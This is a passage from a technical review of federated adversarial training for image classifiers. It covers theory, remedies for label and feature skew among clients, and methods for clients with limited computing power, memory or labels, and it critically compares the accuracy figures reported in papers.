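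Adversarial training is also a minimax problem, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Minimax Optimization in Federated Learning*, list it as an application of federated minimax optimisation. Such theory is hard to apply because of the inner maximisation. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but the proof needs the gradient there to be close to the gradient at the true worst case. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that this usually requires extra structure, such as a loss that is strongly concave in the perturbation. A neural network's loss generally lacks this property.

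Work from 2026 has not removed the difficulty. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026), which concerns radar images, assumes that a simpler function can replace the adversarial loss. This function must be weakly convex, meaning that adding a quadratic term makes it convex. It must also be gradient-dominant, meaning that its gradient can be small only where its value is close to the minimum. The second condition rules out poor solutions where training could get stuck, so the paper assumes away much of what makes deep networks hard to analyse.

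Aldahdooh and colleagues' method changes the server's weights from round to round. In the 2026 version of their paper, they list what a convergence theorem for this method would still need, but do not claim to have one.

### Generalisation bounds

A different line of theory bounds the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected adversarial loss on new data and the loss on the training data. *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) uses on-average stability, which measures how much the expected loss on one client's training example changes when that example is replaced and the model is retrained. If the change is at most some amount, the expected generalisation gap is no larger than that amount. *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability* (2023) had used the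 same idea for ordinary federated learning.

The usual stability proofs need a smooth loss, whose gradient changes gradually with the weights. The adversarial loss is not smooth, because a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a completely different place. Ding and colleagues therefore analyse three ways to approximate it by something smoother. Their preferred one adds random noise to the weights and averages the gradient over Q draws. For FedAvg, it gives a gap of order

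$$\frac{T^{1/4}\log T}{\sqrt Q} + \frac{T^{3/4}\sqrt\Delta}{m\,n_{\min}} + \frac{T\,\big((\epsilon+1)D_{\max}\big)^{1/3}}{m\,n_{\min}}$$

T is the number of rounds, m is the number of clients, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest client's dataset. Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. $D_{\max}$ measures how much the clients' distributions differ from the overall distribution, for both clean and perturbed images. The last term therefore grows with the difference between clients and with the perturbation budget ε.

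The result assumes that the attack finds the exact worst case and that the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/(t+1), whereas Shah and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for each dataset. The bound also grows with every round, and its first term stays the same however much data the clients hold, so it is too loose to predict an actual gap. Adding noise to the weights has the smallest upper bound of the three approximations, but this does not prove that it is the best, because with bounds this loose its true gap could still be larger than the others'.

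In experiments on SVHN with PGD adversarial training, Ding and colleagues measured the gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy. As the theory predicts, it grew with the strength of the attack and with the skew between clients. It was smallest with noise on the weights, and it shrank as the number of clients increased. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a NIN network's robust accuracy fell from 38.0% with two clients to 33.3% with ten, under 10-step PGD after 100 rounds of FedDynAT. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a network that fits its training images badly can have a small gap and still be less robust. Shah and colleagues' split also became more uneven as they added clients, from five main classes per client to one.

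## When clients hold different data

Clients' data can differ in two main ways. Under label skew, clients hold the classes in different proportions, but each class looks the same on every client. Under feature skew, the same class looks different from one client to the next, for example because two hospitals use different scanners. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of ordinary federated learning, lists both among the traits that make clients' updates diverge. Most remedies designed for adversarial training deal with label skew.

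Researchers usually create label skew by drawing each client's share of the images in each class from a Dirichlet distribution. One parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At 100 the split is almost even, at 0.5 it is moderately skewed, and at 0.1 many clients have few or no images of some classes.

### Why attacks make label skew worse

If a client has 900 images of class A and 100 of class B, its best guess for an image that could belong to either class is A, because A is nine times as common in its data. A client with the opposite mix would guess B. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *CalFAT* that label skew always leads to such disagreements. Larger datasets do not remove them, because if every client fits its own data by maximum likelihood, the variance between the clients' weights converges to a constant above zero.

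Adversarial training increases the disagreement between clients because an attack makes more images ambiguous. Suppose each image is a single number, with a mean of 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. If a client has equally many images of each class, the best boundary is at 0. If it has nine times as many A images, the best boundary is at −0.27. An attacker who can move each number by 0.5 can bring the means to 0.5 and −0.5, which moves the second client's best boundary to −0.55. The gap between the boundaries of two clients with opposite mixes therefore doubles, from 0.55 to 1.10. At the client with mostly A images, 98% of the A images are still classified correctly under attack, but only 46% of the B images are.

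In this symmetrical example, averaging the two boundaries gives the right answer, but averaging deep networks works well only while their weights stay close together.

A real client also attacks its own biased network, which can strengthen the bias. It trains on few perturbed images from its rare class and many from its common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, suspect that this shifts the boundary further than ordinary training would, because adversarial examples take longer to fit than clean images. Averaging such networks would then widen the differences in accuracy between clients.

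Some measurements support this account. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, found that client drift on CIFAR-10 grew as clients trained against stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues gave five clients the same well-trained network, and each client trained it adversarially for one pass over its own skewed data. Afterwards, every client's network had 0% clean accuracy on four to seven of the ten classes. They did not repeat the test with ordinary training, so the result shows how quickly skewed data biases a client but not how much the attack adds to that bias.

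The effect on clean accuracy is less certain. Zhang and colleagues report that label skew lowered clean accuracy from 78.8% to 61.1% with ordinary training, and from 58.8% to 15.3% with plain adversarial training. But in another of their tables, accuracy with plain adversarial training falls only from 58.0% to 46.8%, a smaller drop than with ordinary training.

### CalFAT: correcting for class frequency

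CalFAT, Chen and colleagues' method, changes the loss so that clients with different class mixes learn the same thing. By Bayes' rule, a client's class probabilities depend on what each class looks like and how common it is at that client. Under pure label skew, only the class frequencies differ between clients. CalFAT puts these frequencies into the loss so that the network only has to learn what each class looks like.

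Let $f_c(\tilde x)$ be the network's raw score for class c on a perturbed image, and $\pi_c$ the share of class c in the client's data. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{\pi_y\, e^{f_y(\tilde x)}}{\sum_c \pi_c\, e^{f_c(\tilde x)}}$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy after adding $\log \pi_c$ to each score.

For the client with 900 A images and 100 B images, the added terms are log 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for A and log 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for B. B's raw score must therefore be 2.2 points higher than A's for the two classes to get the same probability during training.

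The gradients show why this removes the bias. Suppose the network cannot tell the classes apart yet and gives both a score of 0. Under ordinary cross-entropy, every image pulls towards its own class with a strength of 0.5. The total pull is 450 towards A and 50 towards B, so the network learns to prefer A. With the calibrated loss, each A image pulls with a strength of 0.1 and each B image with 0.9. Both totals are 90, so the scores stay equal.

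A class with no images at a client would have a share of zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so CalFAT adds a small constant to every share. The client then hardly changes that class's score, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would lower it at every step.

The perturbed images also come from a calibrated attack. PGD applies the same correction to the class probabilities and searches for the image whose probabilities differ most from those of the clean image.

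Chen and colleagues proved that with calibration, the variance between clients' weights converges to zero. The proof assumes that each class looks the same at every client. This may hold for the clean images, but each client perturbs them against its own network, so the perturbed images can still differ between clients. The proof also assumes that a single set of weights fits the data best, which is generally not true of deep networks.

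Clients send only their weights, as in FedAvg, and use the class counts only in their own loss. The weights may still reveal something about the data, as in any federated method.

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. FedPGD is plain adversarial training with FedAvg, and FedTRADES uses the TRADES loss instead. MixFAT, by Zizzo and colleagues, perturbs only part of each client's data. FedGAIRAT gives more weight to images near the boundary.

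| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| FedTRADES | 46.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| MixFAT | 53.4% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| FedGAIRAT | 48.4% | 27.2% | 22.0% |
| CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |

CalFAT's accuracy is 18 points higher than FedPGD's on clean images and 4 points higher under PGD, but only 0.4 points higher under AutoAttack. Its main benefit in this test is therefore higher clean accuracy with about the same robustness.

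Most of that benefit comes from correcting scores by class frequency, an older idea. Logit adjustment does this in ordinary training on unbalanced classes. Adding it to FedPGD raised clean accuracy to 59.8%, and adding CalFAT's loss raised it to 63.9%. When all clients had the same class mix, CalFAT and FedTRADES were within half a point of each other on both clean images and PGD. The formula implies this, because adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

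The results at other levels of skew contradict each other. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, CalFAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 25.7% in one table, about two points above the best rival, but 20.4% in another, which would put it below FedPGD. The clean and PGD figures in the two tables agree. The lower figure is more believable, since 25.7% is higher than both CalFAT's accuracy under a single 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack and its AutoAttack result under milder skew.

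### DBFAT: more weight for images near the boundary

Zhang and colleagues proposed DBFAT, which changes the weight of individual images. For each image, the client counts the PGD steps d needed to make its network misclassify it. A low count means that the image is close to the decision boundary. In a batch of m images, image i gets the weight

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^m d_j}$$

If four images need 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, their weights are 0.94, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.44. Images of a rare class tend to lie near the boundary, so they should often get high weights even though the client does not use class counts.

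But with a realistic batch size, the formula gives almost equal weights. In a batch of 64 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.997, and an image that needs ten gets 0.969.

DBFAT also adds a target from the network that the server sent out:

$$\rho\, L\big(f(\tilde x), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\tilde x)\,\|\,f_{\text{glo}}(x)\big)$$

The second term resembles the smoothness loss of TRADES, except that the clean prediction comes from the shared network $f_{\text{glo}}$. That network has learned from every client's data, so its predictions should be less biased towards the classes that one client holds.

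On CIFAR-10, the full method had 52.2% clean accuracy and averaged 27.8% over four attacks. These figures fell to 48.4% and 25.9% without the image weights, and to 51.0% and 26.8% without the shared target. The larger effect of the weights is surprising because they vary little in a large batch. The code may rescale them in a way the formula does not show.

DBFAT needs no extra communication. The clients already have the shared network, and the step counts never leave them.

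### SFAT: more weight for clients with a low loss

Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), by Zhu and colleagues, leaves the clients' training alone and changes how the server averages their networks. The server ranks the K clients by adversarial loss, scaled by the size of their datasets. It then gives more weight to the $\hat K$ clients with the lowest values and less to the others. With $F_k$ for the adversarial loss of client k, the objective becomes

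$$(1+\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{\hat K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=\hat K+1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k$$

where α lies between 0 and 1 and $\hat K$ is at most half of K. At α = 0, this is ordinary federated adversarial training.

Suppose five clients have equally large datasets, α is 0.2, and the server favours only the client with the lowest loss. That client's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and each of the others falls to 0.16. After the server rescales the weights to add up to one, the favoured client counts for 27% of the average and each of the others for 18%.

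SFAT favours clients with low losses, on the reasoning that a high loss marks a client whose attack has pulled its network furthest from the rest. When Zhu and colleagues favoured clients with high losses instead, the differences between clients grew. On a non-IID split of CIFAR-10 with five clients, they saw robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fall late in plain federated adversarial training, and SFAT reduced this fall.

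But a low loss can also mean that a client has an easy task. Telling two classes apart is easier than telling ten apart, so a client with only two classes may have the lowest loss and get the largest weight. Clients with difficult or unusual data would then have less influence on the shared network.

Zhu and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem in which a larger α can give a smaller bound on the gradient. In the example with five clients, the bound is multiplied by 0.88, which is the sum of the new weights before rescaling (0.24 + 4 × 0.16). Multiplying any loss by 0.88 makes its gradient smaller without bringing training closer to a solution, so the theorem does not show that SFAT converges faster. The proof also relies on strong concavity, which neural networks generally lack.

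Each client must send the server one extra number, its adversarial loss. This number does not reveal class counts, though an unusually low loss could suggest that a client has few classes.

A journal version, *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to federations in which some clients train adversarially and others train normally. The extended method, SFAT*, averages the networks in a hierarchy instead of in a single step.

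### EFAT: training on other clients' attacks

A client that attacks only its own network misses the perturbations that would fool other clients' networks. *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets clients exchange adversarial examples. These are made from a public, labelled dataset so that clients don't share private images.

1. The server trains a first network on the public dataset and sends it to the clients, along with a random 5% or 10% of the public images for each.
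2. Each client perturbs its public images with PGD against its own network.
3. The clients exchange the perturbed images.
4. Each client trains on its private images, its own perturbed images and those from the others.
5. The server averages the networks. A new exchange takes place after every five rounds of local training.

Clients send perturbed images as well as weights. The server chose the public images at random, so these images do not reveal which classes a client holds privately. But the method works only if a suitable public dataset exists, and sharing a balanced, labelled dataset would reduce label skew even without an attack.

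Luo and colleagues tested EFAT only with transferred attacks, in which the attacker perturbs images to fool a different network and then uses them on the tested one. These attacks are much weaker than PGD or AutoAttack run directly on the tested network, which explains why EFAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as high as 67% to 72%. The scores are little guide to how EFAT would perform against an attacker who has the network's weights.

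The experiment also shows no harm from label skew for EFAT to repair. With 5% of the public images per client, the comparison method had 72.2% clean accuracy when labels were split almost evenly and 72.5% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, where clients hold very few classes. EFAT improved accuracy under a transferred 20-step attack by about 3 points in both cases, so the gain seems to come from more varied training images.

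### FedBAT: clean images and shared class averages

Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation*, combine two additions in a method called FedBAT. The first is hybrid training, where the client learns from both the clean and the perturbed version of each image. The second is a target for the features, made from the averages of all the clients:

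1. Each client distorts its clean images at random (by cropping, for example), computes their features and averages them for each class.
2. It sends these class averages to the server with its weights.
3. The server averages them over the clients and returns one vector $\bar z_c$ per class.
4. In the next round, each client pulls the features of its perturbed images towards the shared vector for their class.

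With φ for the part of the network that computes features, the loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big) + \big\|\phi(\tilde x)-\bar z_y\big\|_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10, the perturbed images count seven times as much as the clean ones.

Qiao and colleagues call this self-distillation because the targets come from networks with the same architecture. On Fashion-MNIST, hybrid training alone raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and average accuracy under six attacks by 0.7. Adding the shared targets brought the gains to 5.4 and 4.6 points, so most of the gain in robustness came from the targets. On CIFAR-10, the combined gains were only 2.7 and 0.7 points.

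FedBAT reveals more to the server than the other methods do. A client cannot compute an average feature vector for a class it has no images of, so the server can tell which classes the client is missing. Clients do not send class counts, because the server gives every client's vector the same weight. Qiao and colleagues argue that averaging protects privacy, but this protection is weak for rare classes, because the average for a class with one image is that image's feature vector.

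### Comparing the remedies

Each group reports that its method beats the others, but their baselines differ widely. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. "Dirichlet" is the parameter of the distribution used to split the data among clients. In both experiments with 100 clients, ten took part in each round.

| Experiment | Dirichlet | FedPGD | CalFAT | DBFAT | FedBAT |
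|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 5 clients | 0.1 | 47.0 / 22.5 | 64.7 / 22.9 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 100 clients | 0.5 | 15.3 / 8.6 | – | 52.2 / 21.2 | – |
| Qiao and colleagues, 5 clients, a tenth of the data | 0.5 | 43.3 / 20.2 | 43.9 / 20.3 | 44.3 / 19.8 | 46.0 / 20.7 |
| Qiao and colleagues, 100 clients | 0.5 | 24.4 / 15.6 | 24.4 / 14.8 | 24.8 / 15.4 | 25.3 / 15.8 |

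DBFAT beat FedPGD by 37 points on clean images and almost 13 under AutoAttack, but those margins depend on a FedPGD network that barely learned anything. In the same experiment, DBFAT beat AVMixup, the best of the other methods, by 4.0 points on clean images and 1.8 under AutoAttack. In Zhang and colleagues' other table, AVMixup has 61.2% clean accuracy on non-IID data, compared with DBFAT's 52.2%. The two tables may use different data splits.

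CalFAT's results on SVHN have the same problem. FedPGD scored 19.6% on clean images and 19.5% under PGD, which suggests that it assigned nearly every image to the same class. CalFAT scored 84.2% on clean images and 32.6% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack score was 19 points higher than FedPGD's, but only one point higher than that of FedGAIRAT, which had trained properly. CalFAT beat FedGAIRAT by 26 points on clean images.

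Only Qiao and colleagues tested CalFAT, DBFAT and FedBAT under the same conditions. With five clients, the adversarially trained methods in the table score within one point of each other under AutoAttack. If they also reduced the test set to a tenth, each score comes from about 1,000 images and has a standard error of more than one point, so the ranking could be due to chance.

That comparison is also a poor test of remedies for label skew, because skew barely affected accuracy. On an even split, FedPGD had 43.7% clean accuracy and 19.9% under AutoAttack, practically the same as on the skewed one. The small number of images probably limited every method more than skew did. In the experiment with 100 clients, even ordinary FedAvg reached only 37.2% clean accuracy, so training had probably stopped too early to show any differences.

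By contrast, skew clearly reduced clean accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where FedPGD scored 75.9% with an even split and 47.0% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. CalFAT, which corrects for class frequency, recovered more than half of that loss. This correction is therefore the best-supported remedy for lost clean accuracy under severe label skew. Under AutoAttack, none of these experiments shows a gain of more than about two points over the best properly trained alternative.

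SFAT and EFAT are missing from the table because none of these three groups tested them. FedDynAT is also missing, but it changes only the number of local passes, so it could be combined with any of the methods.

### Feature skew

Correcting for class frequency does not help when the same class looks different at different clients. If two clients hold the same number of each digit, CalFAT applies the same correction to both, even if one has handwritten digits and the other has photographs of house numbers. Chen and colleagues left this problem, called feature skew, for later work.

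SFAT could make matters worse when one client holds handwritten digits and another holds house numbers. Handwritten digits are easier to classify, so the client holding them would tend to have the lower loss and get more weight. The shared network would then learn less from the house numbers.

Luo and colleagues tested EFAT on five collections of digit images that differ in appearance. Four clients each held one collection, and a separate network trained on the fifth produced transferred attacks with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3. They repeated the test until each collection had been used to train the separate network.

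They also tested two simpler versions of EFAT to find out which part helps. In one, clients train on the public images without perturbing them. In the other, each client perturbs its own public images but receives clean ones from the others. In the comparison method, clients train on perturbed versions of their private images and use no public ones. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Source of the attack | No public images | Clean public images | Own attacks only | Exchanged attacks (EFAT) |
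|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits | 61.8% | 78.1% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| USPS (scanned post) | 78.1% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| MNIST-M (coloured backgrounds) | 58.6% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.2% | 33.8% | 48.8% | 45.5% |
| MNIST (handwriting) | 90.1% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Average | 63.1% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 77.0% |

Exchanging attacks, the main idea of EFAT, made no difference on average. About 10 of the 14 points gained came from the clean public images, which show every client what the other collections look like. The rest came from each client's attacks on its own share.

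The attacked images also apparently came from the fifth collection, which no client held privately, so a network could fail on them because of the attack or because the digits were unfamiliar. The scores at least partly fit the second explanation, because they are highest on MNIST and lowest on SVHN, the easiest and hardest of these collections for ordinary classifiers.

Real clients often have both kinds of skew. In the handwriting data that Zizzo and colleagues used, each user has a personal style. Nguyen and colleagues note that users in such datasets also contribute very different numbers of characters. Either difference could explain part of the accuracy lost on the handwriting data compared with pooled training.

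FedBAT's class averages might suit feature skew better than the other remedies, because they give all images of a class the same target, even when the images look different. But if a class looks very different at two clients, the average of its features may match neither client's images, and pulling both towards it could remove details the classifier needs. Qiao and colleagues varied only the class proportions between clients, so their experiments do not show which effect is larger.

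## Federated clients with little computing power or no labels

Clients differ in computing power as well as in data, and adversarial training requires a lot of computation. With a ten-step attack, a client computes ten gradients to perturb each batch of images and one more to update the weights. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, so a phone that takes five minutes for an ordinary round would take almost an hour for an adversarial one.

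The attack steps run one after another, so they need no more memory than ordinary training. But adversarial training works best with large networks. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared small networks with ones that need five times as much memory. On CIFAR-10, the large network's accuracy was 13 points higher on clean images and 2 points higher under 20-step PGD. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, the differences were 21 and 6 points.

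A device with too little memory can still train a large network by swapping, which means moving parts of the network to storage and back. Swapping is slow, and the device has to repeat it for each of the eleven gradients.

### Single-step attacks

FGSM perturbs an image with one gradient, which reduces the gradient computations per training step from eleven to two. But the network may learn to resist only FGSM, as Mądry and colleagues found with large perturbation budgets. Anyone who trains this way should therefore test the network with PGD or AutoAttack.

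*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) used FGSM for brain-computer interfaces, which use electrical signals on the scalp to infer what a person is imagining or paying attention to. These recordings can reveal mental illness, so each person's data stay with one client. The trained network has to work for a new person whose data were not used in training.

SAFE combines FGSM training with two other techniques. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. With this step, training computes three gradients per batch. Local normalisation keeps each client's batch-normalisation layers out of the averaging and computes the mean and variance from each batch, even in testing.

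The table shows results for a dataset with six imagined movements, where guessing would give 16.7% accuracy. The last column averages accuracy under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

| Version | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.5% | 10.3% |
| FGSM training only | 26.1% | 20.3% |
| Local normalisation only | 42.3% | 12.9% |
| Both | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Both, with weight perturbation (SAFE) | 41.9% | 27.8% |

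Because the table's average includes FGSM, it could hide a failure under the stronger attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. Even if FGSM did not lower SAFE's accuracy at all, SAFE would still need to average about 21% under the other two to produce the figure in the table. The network therefore kept some robustness to them, though in that extreme case its accuracy would be only a little better than guessing.

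This is weak evidence that FGSM is safe for images, because the training budget was only 0.03 standard deviations of the signal, while 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is roughly 0.12 standard deviations of the pixel values. Jia and colleagues do not report how much time or memory FGSM saved. FGSM did not lower clean accuracy compared with PGD, since a federated method that trains on PGD examples scored 25.9% on the same dataset.

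### FedRBN: passing robustness to weaker clients

Another option is to run the attack only on clients with enough computing power. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed FedRBN, which passes robustness to the other clients through batch-normalisation statistics. Like ACL, FedRBN keeps one set of statistics for clean images and another for perturbed ones.

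1. Strong clients train on clean and perturbed images, and send both sets of statistics to the server with their weights.
2. Weak clients train only on clean images, so they lack the set for perturbed images.
3. For each weak client, the server estimates the missing set by averaging those of the strong clients. It gives more weight to strong clients whose clean statistics resemble the weak client's.
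4. The weak client freezes this estimate and passes each clean image through the network twice, once with each set. It trains the other weights to classify the image correctly both times.

Step 4 adapts the weights to the borrowed statistics without running an attack. This step doubles a weak client's computation, but adversarial training would take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

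Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on clients with feature skew. Fifty clients held images of digits from five collections, and thirty held images from DomainNet, which includes photographs, paintings and sketches. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 7-step PGD at 8/255.

| Clients that train adversarially | Digits | DomainNet | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.9 / 62.0 | 61.6 / 35.7 | 100% |
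| A fifth, without step 4 | 83.5 / 51.0 | 62.5 / 21.4 | 30% |
| A fifth, with step 4 | 87.3 / 55.8 | 62.5 / 28.1 | 40% |

Hong and colleagues estimate that FedRBN needs less than a third of the computation of full adversarial training, but this holds only without step 4. Under AutoAttack, FedRBN had 48.3% accuracy on the digits, compared with 32.9% for FedAvg with the same share of adversarially trained clients.

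"Free" adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient to update both the perturbation and the weights. When every client used it with FedAvg, with about the same total computation as FedRBN, the network had 63.6% clean accuracy and 47.1% accuracy under PGD. FedRBN had 86.2% and 56.1%.

FedRBN did much worse in an independent test where most clients lacked the computing power to run the attack. Tang and colleagues measured 84.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 39.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.0% when every client trained adversarially. On Caltech-256, FedRBN had 78.4% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack. The clients in these tests mainly had label skew, whereas Hong and colleagues designed FedRBN for feature skew.

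### FedProphet: training one block at a time

FedProphet, Tang and colleagues' own method, lets every client train adversarially but reduces the memory it needs.

1. The server divides the network into consecutive blocks, each small enough for the client with the least memory.
2. Clients adversarially train the first block, with a temporary linear classifier on top.
3. When accuracy stops improving, the server freezes the block. Its output features become the input to the next block.
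4. Clients train the next block in the same way, except that PGD now perturbs these features instead of the pixels.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the last block.

A block can resist attacks according to its temporary classifier and still pass large changes on to the next block. This happens when the features change in a direction that the temporary classifier ignores. Tang and colleagues therefore add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|z\|^2$ on the features z. If no allowed perturbation can raise the block's loss by more than c, then the features move by at most

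$$\|\Delta z\| \le \frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

where g is the length of the loss gradient with respect to z. The penalty guarantees very little at the strength they used, μ = 10⁻⁵. Even with g = 0 and c = 0.5, the bound is about 316. In their experiments, raising μ from zero to this value improved robust accuracy only slightly.

Two rules on the server matter more. One adjusts the size of the feature perturbation, increasing it when clean accuracy becomes too high relative to robust accuracy. The other gives clients with more computing power several blocks to train together, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest client takes to train one block.

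Tang and colleagues simulated 100 clients with skewed labels. FedProphet reduced the memory requirement from 302 to about 60 megabytes on CIFAR-10 and from 1,130 to about 224 megabytes on Caltech-256. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD. "More weak devices" means the simulation picked weak devices more often.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | Caltech-256, more weak devices |
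|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with swapping | 79.7 / 56.8 | 46.6 / 19.8 | 46.6 / 19.8 |
| FedProphet | 77.8 / 59.2 | 45.0 / 19.7 | 43.4 / 14.9 |
| Without adjusting the perturbation | 79.0 / 57.0 | 60.0 / 10.8 | 53.6 / 8.1 |
| Without extra blocks for strong clients | 71.7 / 57.2 | 14.7 / 7.9 | 14.7 / 7.9 |

In the table's three settings, FedProphet was 2.4, 10.8 and 7.7 times as fast as training the whole network with swapping. With more weak devices, it lost almost 5 points of robust accuracy on Caltech-256, although Tang and colleagues say that it matches or exceeds full training in every setting. It also needs some strong clients, because clean accuracy on Caltech-256 would fall to 14.7% if every client could train only one block at a time (last row).

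The CIFAR-10 accuracies are surprisingly high. The fully trained network reaches 55.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network, which is larger and was trained with all the data in one place. Comparisons between methods within the study are therefore more reliable than comparisons with other work.

### PM-AFL: learning from a robust teacher

On phones, communication is often a tighter limit than computation. *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) introduces PM-AFL, which reduces communication by training a small network with help from a robust pretrained one, the teacher. Each client has a copy of the teacher and trains its small network to give both clean and perturbed images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones. An extended version, PM-AFL++,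 also uses blends of two images and aligns predictions on perturbed images with the shared network's predictions on clean ones.

The results are for CIFAR-10 with severe label skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), with FedPGD as the baseline.

| Method | Weights sent | Rounds | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPGD | 11.69 million | 200 | 28.8% | 17.2% |
| Teacher on clean images only | 0.30 million | 150 | 56.8% | 3.2% |
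| Teacher on perturbed images only | 0.30 million | 150 | 45.6% | 15.8% |
| PM-AFL | 0.30 million | 150 | 45.8% | 18.7% |
| PM-AFL++ | 0.30 million | 150 | 47.9% | 20.2% |

A client that took part in every round would upload 45 million numbers instead of 2.3 billion, about 52 times fewer. Most of that reduction comes from the smaller network. The table has no FedPGD result for a network of that size, so it cannot show how much accuracy the teacher adds.

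FedPGD is also a weak baseline here. Its clean accuracy was 18 points higher in Chen and colleagues' experiments with the same Dirichlet parameter, although their set-up may have differed in other ways. The table also leaves out the work of training the teacher, sending it to every client once, and running it on the clients during training.

### Lorica: low-rank updates and personal classifiers

Clients can also start from a large pretrained network and change only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product AB of two narrow matrices. The variant LoRA-FA freezes A too and trains only B. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA-FA trains 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824.

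*Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) first tested LoRA-FA without federated learning. On CIFAR-10, LoRA-FA raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, from 59.0% to 62.1%, but lowered that of ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from 54.4% to 46.7%.

The federated method Lorica has two phases. In the first, clients adversarially train the low-rank part and a classifier. They send only the low-rank part to the server, so each client keeps a classifier suited to its own data. The server groups similar clients and sends each client two averages, one shared by all clients and one for its group. A penalty pulls the client's weights towards a mixture of the two. In the second phase, each client uses clean images to retrain a few layers, which are chosen to improve clean accuracy without losing much robustness.

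Qi and colleagues measured the savings on real devices. These are the results for ViT-L, a larger transformer, on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in vehicles:

| | Full adversarial training | Lorica |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 11.4 GB | 5.4 GB |
| Time per pass through the data | 40 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Upload time | 48.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Training time falls much less than upload time because each attack step still runs through the whole network, including the frozen weights.

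With 15 clients and mild label skew on CIFAR-10, ViT-B trained with Lorica had 60.8% clean accuracy and 57.5% under PGD, compared with 50.1% and 43.4% for FedAvg with TRADES. Sylva, an earlier method from the same group, came closest with 59.0% and 55.0%. Qi and colleagues did not test against AutoAttack, and their PGD results look unreliable because FedAvg with plain adversarial training scored 39.3% on clean images but 42.5% under PGD. Robust accuracy should never exceed clean accuracy.

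Lorica was also tested with malicious clients that flipped their training labels or sent harmful weights. Within each group, the server discards updates that lie unusually far from the group's median. Lorica kept higher clean and robust accuracy than Sylva combined with either of two standard defences (the median or the trimmed mean). Its lead grew with the share of attackers, but the tests included only one or two attackers among the 15 clients (5% to 15%).

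This filter can misclassify honest clients with unusual data as attackers. In a preliminary test, a malicious client's updates overlapped with those of some honest clients. The convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that, on average, the filtered update equals the honest clients' update.

### Clients without labels

All five methods, including that of Qi and colleagues, are designed for clients with labelled data. Methods developed for pooled data offer several substitutes for missing labels, but each has a new difficulty when the data stay with the clients.

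Clients with labels could train an ordinary classifier with FedAvg, and the server could send it to the other clients to produce pseudo-labels. Label skew would make the classifier's error rate vary between clients. If it is right on 90% of all images but only 70% of cats, a client that holds mostly cats gets nearly 30% wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues found little harm from error rates up to 23%, but they trained on correctly labelled images at the same time. An unlabelled client has no such images, so nothing would correct its network's mistakes until the server averages the networks.

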